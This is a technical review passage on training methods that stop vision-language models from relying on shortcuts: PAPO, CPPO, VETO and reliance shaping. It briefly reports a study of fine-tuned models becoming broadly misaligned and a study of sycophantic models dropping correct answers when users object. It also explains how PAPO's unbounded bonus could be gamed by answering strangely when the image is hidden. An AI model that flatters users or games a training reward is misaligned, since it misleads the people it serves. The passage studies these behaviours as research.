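Published in July 2025, *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the format of the answer alone and changes the objective. Wang and colleagues examined 200 errors by a VLM trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, compares how likely the model finds its own answer $o$ with the original image $v$ and with a copy $v_m$ in which most patches are hidden:

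$$r = \frac{p_\theta(o \mid x, v)}{p_\theta(o \mid x, v_m)}, \qquad D = r - \ln r - 1$$

$D$ is their estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the two images. The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma D - \eta_1 H(v) - \eta_2 H(v_m)$$

$H(v)$ and $H(v_m)$ are the entropies of the model's predictions given each image. If the model ignores the image, the two probabilities are equal and $D$ is zero.

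Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 47.9% accuracy when trained with GRPO and 49.9% with PAPO. The 7B model's average rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, and from 54.1% to 59.4% on the benchmarks that depend most on the image. About three fifths of the 7B model's overall gain came from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. PAPO also reduced perception errors by 30.5%. The largest overall accuracy gain that Wang and colleagues report, a relative improvement of 17.5%, is over a variant of GRPO whose training had collapsed.

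Wang and colleagues recommend hiding 60% to 80% of the image in random patches. On the image-dependent benchmarks, the 3B model's relative gain over GRPO was 2.3% with 40% hidden, 4.5% with 60%, 2.7% with 80% and 2.3% with a black image. These figures support 60% but give little reason to prefer 80% to 40%. They suggest that a black image teaches the model to attend to images regardless of their content.

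The main danger is that $D$ has no upper limit. Suppose the photograph shows a green banana and the model answers "green":

| Model's behaviour | Probability with the photograph | Probability with most of it hidden | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the photograph | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Is less sure when it can't see | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Answers strangely when it can't see | 0.9 | 0.003 | 293 |

The last model reads the photograph no better than the second, but its bonus is over 300 times as large. Even with $\gamma = 0.02$, the bonus is about 5.9, which can easily outweigh the reward for a correct answer. As published, $D$ also grows when the answer is more likely with the image hidden, so it rewards any difference between the two predictions.

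Wang and colleagues found that training collapsed when the bonus was too strong. At $\gamma = 0.02$, the 7B model began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. At $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's accuracy fell to 34.4%, and the entropy terms could not prevent collapse at that setting. Larger models and black images made collapse more likely.

The objective penalises the entropies with both the original image and the image with hidden patches, because both rose during a collapse. A model that spreads its predictions widely when patches are hidden gives every particular answer a low probability, which inflates $D$. With the 7B model at $\gamma = 0.02$, penalising both entropies prevented the collapse and gave the 61.7% average. Penalising only the entropy with the original image gave 61.1%, and a stronger KL penalty towards the reference model gave 60.4%. Penalising only the entropy with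 hidden patches merely delayed the collapse.

The entropy terms make training more stable, but a model could still keep its entropy low and inflate $D$ by confidently answering "purple" whenever patches are missing. Developers should therefore also test PAPO models with edited images.

### CPPO

PAPO applies its bonus to every token, including steps such as solving an equation, and to wrong answers as well as right ones. Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) object to both in *CPPO*, published in January 2026. Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization (CPPO) adds these steps to GRPO:

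1. Hide most of the image and measure how much the entropy of each token in the answer rises.
2. Select the half of the tokens whose entropy rises most, and treat these as the ones that depend on perception.
3. Make a second altered image that keeps the relevant content, for example by changing the colours slightly or rotating it a little.
4. If the answer has a positive advantage, train the selected tokens so that the model's predictions stay close to those with the second image and move away from those with most of the image hidden.

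With $K^+$ for the KL divergence from the original predictions to those with the content kept, and $K^-$ for the divergence to those with it hidden, the loss on a token is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{-K^+/\tau}}{e^{-K^+/\tau} + e^{-K^-/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference between the two divergences. If the model ignores the image, both divergences are zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. With $\tau = 1$ and $K^+ = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.14 when $K^-$ is 2 and to 0.00005 when $K^-$ is 10. Unlike PAPO's bonus, it then gives the model almost no reason to exaggerate the difference further.

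Rezaei and colleagues trained with the same data and number of steps as PAPO and tested on seven benchmarks:

| Average accuracy | GRPO | PAPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 37.8% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.7% | 46.8% | 48.2% |

PAPO barely improves on GRPO here, perhaps partly because the counting benchmark isn't included. Visionary-R1 averaged 35.5%, below GRPO, but its training data were different.

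Choosing tokens seems to matter. In a smaller experiment on geometry problems, CPPO's average accuracy was 38.6% with half of the tokens selected, 36.2% with all of them and 31.6% with only 5%, while GRPO's was 34.7%. CPPO takes 39% longer to train than GRPO, but it scored 40.5% on four benchmarks, against 39.5% for GRPO with twice the usual training.

CPPO could still miss a shortcut the model has already learned, because it identifies perception tokens by how much more uncertain the model becomes without the image. The video model that Shin and colleagues fine-tuned stayed confident when they withheld the video. If a VLM is just as confident in "yellow" without the photograph, that token's entropy hardly rises, and CPPO may not select it, even though it is the word that most needs correcting. Restricting the loss to successful answers doesn't exclude shortcuts either, because a correct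 guess has a positive advantage whenever other answers in its group are wrong. A developer could select tokens more safely by marking the words that state visual facts, whether or not the model currently uses the image to produce them.

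## Constraining weight updates and internal features

The corrections described so far change what a model trains on or how training scores its answers. Two methods from November 2026 act on the model's internals instead. VETO keeps fine-tuning from building on activity patterns that text alone produces. Reliance shaping penalises the effect of a chosen concept on the output.

### How VETO limits the update

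Shin and colleagues developed VETO (Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection) for the video shortcut that their blind filter had failed to prevent. It builds on LoRA, whose small update to each frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. For an incoming activation $h$, the output becomes

$$(W + BA)\,h$$

The matrix $A$ determines which features of the activation the update responds to, and $B$ turns them into a change in the output. VETO restricts $A$ in four steps:

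1. Run the base model on 400 questions with their options but without their videos, and record the activations that enter each weight matrix. This needs no labels, and the 400 questions stay out of training.
2. For each matrix, find the smallest set of directions that carries 95% of the energy of these activations, meaning their average squared length.
3. Fine-tune with LoRA and the ordinary SFT loss.
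4. After every optimiser step, remove the part of $A$ that lies along those directions.

The directions in the second step are the leading eigenvectors of the average of $hh^\top$ over all the recorded activations, and each eigenvalue is the energy along its direction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of 250 directions out of 3,584 is enough. If the columns of $U$ are the retained directions, the fourth step is

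$$A \leftarrow AP, \qquad P = I - UU^\top$$

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, which is the score for the answer "moving the cup up". Suppose the question and options alone produce the activation (4, 3), and adding the video changes it to (1, 7). The text direction is then $u = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the projector is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

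If the base weights are (0.5, 0) and training proposes to add (1, 2), the projection changes that update to (−0.6, 0.8). The score for "up" is then:

| | Text only | With the video |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 0.5 |
| After the ordinary update | 12 | 15.5 |
| After the projected update | 2 | 5.5 |

The ordinary update raises the score by 10 without the video, which is the shortcut. The projected update leaves the text-only score at 2 and keeps the 5 points that depend on the video.

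The same holds for any $u$ made up of the retained directions. Since $Pu = 0$,

$$(W + BAP)\,u = Wu$$

The layer therefore responds to $u$ exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Training can't teach it to use these directions to predict the answer, or reduce any use it already makes of them. If the base model has a prior that bananas are yellow, VETO does not remove it.

The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5% of the energy, so part of a shortcut could still form there. The video also changes the activations less neatly than in the example. With the video present, about 88% of the energy at the text positions still lies along the retained directions, which leaves only the other 12% for the update to learn from.

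*OPLoRA* (2025) also projects LoRA updates, but does so to prevent forgetting. It takes its directions from the pretrained weights rather than from activations, and protects the strongest ones by projecting on both the input and output sides of the update. Projecting on the input side is enough for VETO because it is designed to preserve the response to certain inputs.

### VETO and the alternatives

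Shin and colleagues compared VETO with a change to the data and two changes to the loss, all on Something-Something v2 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Accuracy with video | Rise in text-only accuracy (points) | Cost of one epoch, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.6% | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| SFT with reshuffled options | 89.4% | 30.2 | 1.0 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 83.4% | 13.3 | 5.1 |
| mDPO | 87.0% | 26.1 | 3.2 |
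| VETO | 89.2% | 6.0 | 1.1 |

VETO removed most of the rise in text-only accuracy and lowered accuracy with the video by only 0.4 points. The remaining 6.0-point rise may be a return to chance rather than a shortcut, because the blind filter had pushed the base model below chance and VETO's text-only accuracy of 25.3% is almost exactly the 25.7% expected from guessing. A small shortcut may survive, however, because the VETO model scored 30.2% when Shin and colleagues left the video in the input but blocked attention to it.

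The comparison is less informative about the other methods. Shin and colleagues trained Learned-Mixin+H and mDPO only once each, using the published settings, which for Learned-Mixin+H included a penalty strength chosen for a different dataset. They also left out Chen and Li's Language Bias Regularization, which has nearly the same aim as VETO but works through the loss. Most of the training time for Learned-Mixin+H comes from training the biased model once, so over ten epochs it would take about 1.4 times as long as SFT, not five times.

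VETO also suppressed the shortcut in the other six VLMs tested, with nearly the same gain in accuracy as SFT. Fine-tuning with VETO on NExT-QA and STAR, which have freely written questions, raised text-only accuracy by only 1.3 points on each. Accuracy with the video was within half a point of SFT's.

The VETO model learned to answer confidently from the video without becoming confident when the video was missing. Without the video, the entropy of its answers was 0.93 nats, close to the base model's and far above the 0.22 nats after SFT. With the video, the entropy was 0.03 nats after either method.

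### Gains on new data

VETO was more accurate than SFT on all six benchmarks that differed from the training data:

| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, VETO | Text-only rise, SFT | Text-only rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9% | 63.5% | 66.9% | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 10.9 | 5.6 |
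| MVBench | 58.0% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4% | 44.3% | 46.4% | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0% | 65.8% | 67.6% | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The advantage is between 1.5 and 3.4 points, and it is consistent enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The retained directions also fit text outside the calibration data. They carry 78% to 84% of the energy of the text-only activations on these benchmarks, whereas the same number of random directions would carry about 7%.

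Shin and colleagues conclude that the model gains more because VETO suppresses the shortcut. The larger gain could also come from reduced forgetting, since VETO preserves much of how the base model processes text. On MVBench, for example, SFT made the model worse and VETO only restored the base model's accuracy.

A control that blocked the same number of random directions scored 62.1% on Perception Test, closer to SFT than to VETO. This rules out the number of blocked directions as the cause. But random directions carry so little of the activity that blocking them hardly constrains the model, so the control can't separate the two explanations. Comparing VETO with a general penalty on forgetting would be a better test.

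### Which directions to block, and when

Shin and colleagues also varied the directions and the timing of the projection on Something-Something v2:

| | Accuracy with video | Rise in text-only accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, same number | 89.6% | 30.4 |
| 90% of the energy (106 directions) | 88.6% | 12.9 |
| 95% of the energy (250 directions) | 89.2% | 6.0 |
| 99% of the energy (928 directions) | 89.5% | 1.1 |
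| 95%, projected only before training | 88.7% | 30.0 |
| 95%, projected only after training | 82.4% | 2.4 |

Blocking 99% of the energy probably doesn't reduce the shortcut further, even though the drop from 6.0 to 1.1 points makes this setting look best. Text-only accuracy is then 20.4%, which is below chance, so the model is mostly repeating the wrong guesses that the blind filter selected for. The stricter setting also closes a quarter of the input dimensions to new learning, compared with 7% at the usual setting.

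The projection has to follow every training step. When it was applied only at the start, the update drifted back towards the text directions, and by the fourth epoch about 30% of its size lay along them. Applying it only at the end also removes the shortcut but lowers accuracy by seven points, evidently because ordinary SFT had come to use those directions for some of its correct answers with the video as well. When the projection follows every step, the model learns to reach nearly the same accuracy as ordinary SFT without using those directions.

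### What VETO also blocks

VETO doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate new use of text. If a hospital fine-tunes a VLM on scans and questions full of local abbreviations, the model has to learn what the abbreviations mean, and much of that learning may need the directions VETO blocks. The video experiments wouldn't reveal this problem, because their questions use everyday words and the answer is a single letter. A developer could perhaps teach the abbreviations first, on separate text, and then apply VETO, but nobody has tested this.

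The evidence also comes only from multiple-choice questions about video, where text-only accuracy is easy to measure. Free-form answers have no equally direct measure of the shortcut. Shin and colleagues have so far implemented the projection only for LoRA.

Visual shortcuts are even harder to block. If a robot ignores its instructions, a developer could collect activations with the instruction withheld and block those directions, but this would interfere with what the robot has to learn about what it sees, such as where to grip a handle. Text-only activations also wouldn't reveal a shortcut that relies on the image, as with the four-eared rabbit.

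### Penalising the effect of a concept

A developer who can name the unwanted concept can target only that concept. The bluntest way is to delete it from the model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. Removing a small set of directions at three layers throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned responses from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deletion is a poor fit when the model needs the concept for something else. For example, a system that screens job applications may need an applicant's gender to write a grammatical letter, but gender shouldn't affect the score.

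Reliance shaping leaves the concept in place and penalises its effect on the output. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, introduced it at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They start by choosing a layer and collecting its activations for examples with and without the concept. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the concept's direction $v$. Training then minimises

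$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z)^2\big], \qquad \nu(z) = \nabla s(z) \cdot v$$

Here $z$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $s(z)$ is the score that the rest of the model computes from it, such as the score for "waterbird". $\nu$ is how fast the score changes as the activation moves along $v$, so it is zero when a small change in the concept has no effect. A common variant, Gradient × Input, multiplies $\nu$ by the amount of the concept present, $z \cdot v$. Another variant, Shuffle, replaces the amount of the concept in the activation with the amount from a different example and penalises the resulting change in the score.

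This can work even when a cue predicts every training label. Suppose that every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every landbird on land. Let one feature represent the bird and another the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the score be a weighted sum of the two:

| Weight on bird, weight on background | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land | Penalty |
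|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

All three classifiers give the same scores on every training image, so they have the same task loss, but the penalty favours the one that ignores the background. Fel and colleagues prove more generally, for linear scores on fixed activations, that if some solution with the lowest task loss ignores the concept, a penalty of any positive strength selects such a solution.

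Methods such as group DRO and Just Train Twice can't help here, because they give more weight to counterexamples and the training set contains none. Reliance shaping gets the missing information from the examples used to find $v$, in which the concept must vary independently of the answer.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

Fel and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images in which the background always matched the bird. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both land and water, without using the birds' class labels. They then fine-tuned all of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the versions of the penalty.

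This is strong evidence that the penalty can correct a shortcut that the training labels fully support. But the case is unusually favourable, because the experimenters knew the shortcut and could paste the same bird onto two backgrounds. If a developer had labels for those 64 birds, they could also add the pairs to the training set and directly break the link between the shortcut and the labels.

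Fel and colleagues recalculated $v$ every 100 steps because, if the direction stays fixed while the whole model trains, the model can start to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty doesn't cover. With the vision model frozen, estimating $v$ as the difference of averages gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% when they used the direction of a classifier trained to detect the background. The classifier's direction is the one that best separates land from water, which may not be the direction along which the activations move when the background changes.

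More generally, training against an internal detector can make that detector less reliable, so developers should also test the model's behaviour.

The penalty can also apply only in certain contexts, which is useful when a cue is sometimes legitimate. In one demonstration, Fel and colleagues specified that a classifier should recognise golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise. On images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, compared with about 7% for hiding the ball. On images without a tee, the classifier relied on the ball. A similar rule might let a model use a base rate only when a photograph is blurred, provided the model has an internal feature for blur.

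### Chest drains in X-rays

The chest X-ray experiment addressed a more realistic shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of a frozen medical vision model. They used 576 X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain perfectly predicted the disease in the training data.

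Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced data. Reliance shaping closed most of that gap using a drain direction estimated from 600 labelled X-rays.

They also tried to find the shortcut automatically. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler features, produced 120 features that separated the two classes well. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the five X-rays that activated it most strongly and scored how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. Even with a version of the prompt that never mentioned drains, Claude picked out tubes, along with electrode wires, printed text and image borders. Some versions of the penalty that used several directions derived from these features matched or exceeded the result from balanced data.

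This makes reliance shaping more practical, because a developer may not know every misleading cue in advance. But Fel and colleagues still needed drain labels, because they chose the penalty strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which can't be calculated without knowing who has a drain. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about ten points. The results are consistent with the method matching balanced training, but the test set is too small to show whether it does better. Random guessing would score 50%, so even the balanced classifier was far from useful in its worst group.

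The regularity in Shin and colleagues' video questions is still unknown, so developers have no concept to penalise, and VETO is the better fit. Reliance shaping might suit the four-eared rabbit case, because a developer could penalise the effect of the animal's species on the model's ear count.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The third experiment concerned a pattern spread thinly across a whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a language model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

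The preference data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not give in to a false claim in any of them. The behaviour depended on which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

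Blank and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 models that they trained on answers from different pairs of answer-writing models. The larger the ratio between the two answer-writing models' rates, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between the answers seems to account for much of it. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect.

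Fel and colleagues applied reliance shaping to the same DPO stage. They computed $v$ from the difference between replies that gave in and replies that held firm, and used the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one as $s$. This kept sycophancy near its level after SFT and average accuracy on six benchmarks near its level after ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data and changing the reward did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also makes the model learn less from DPO.

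Only the Gradient × Input version of the penalty worked well here. Shuffle gave poor results, although it had been among the best versions on Waterbirds, so a version's success on images is weak evidence that it will work in preference training.

The measure of sycophancy is also narrow because it counts only cases in which the model's first answer was correct. A model that rejected every correction would therefore score perfectly. A developer should also test whether the model accepts corrections from users who are right.
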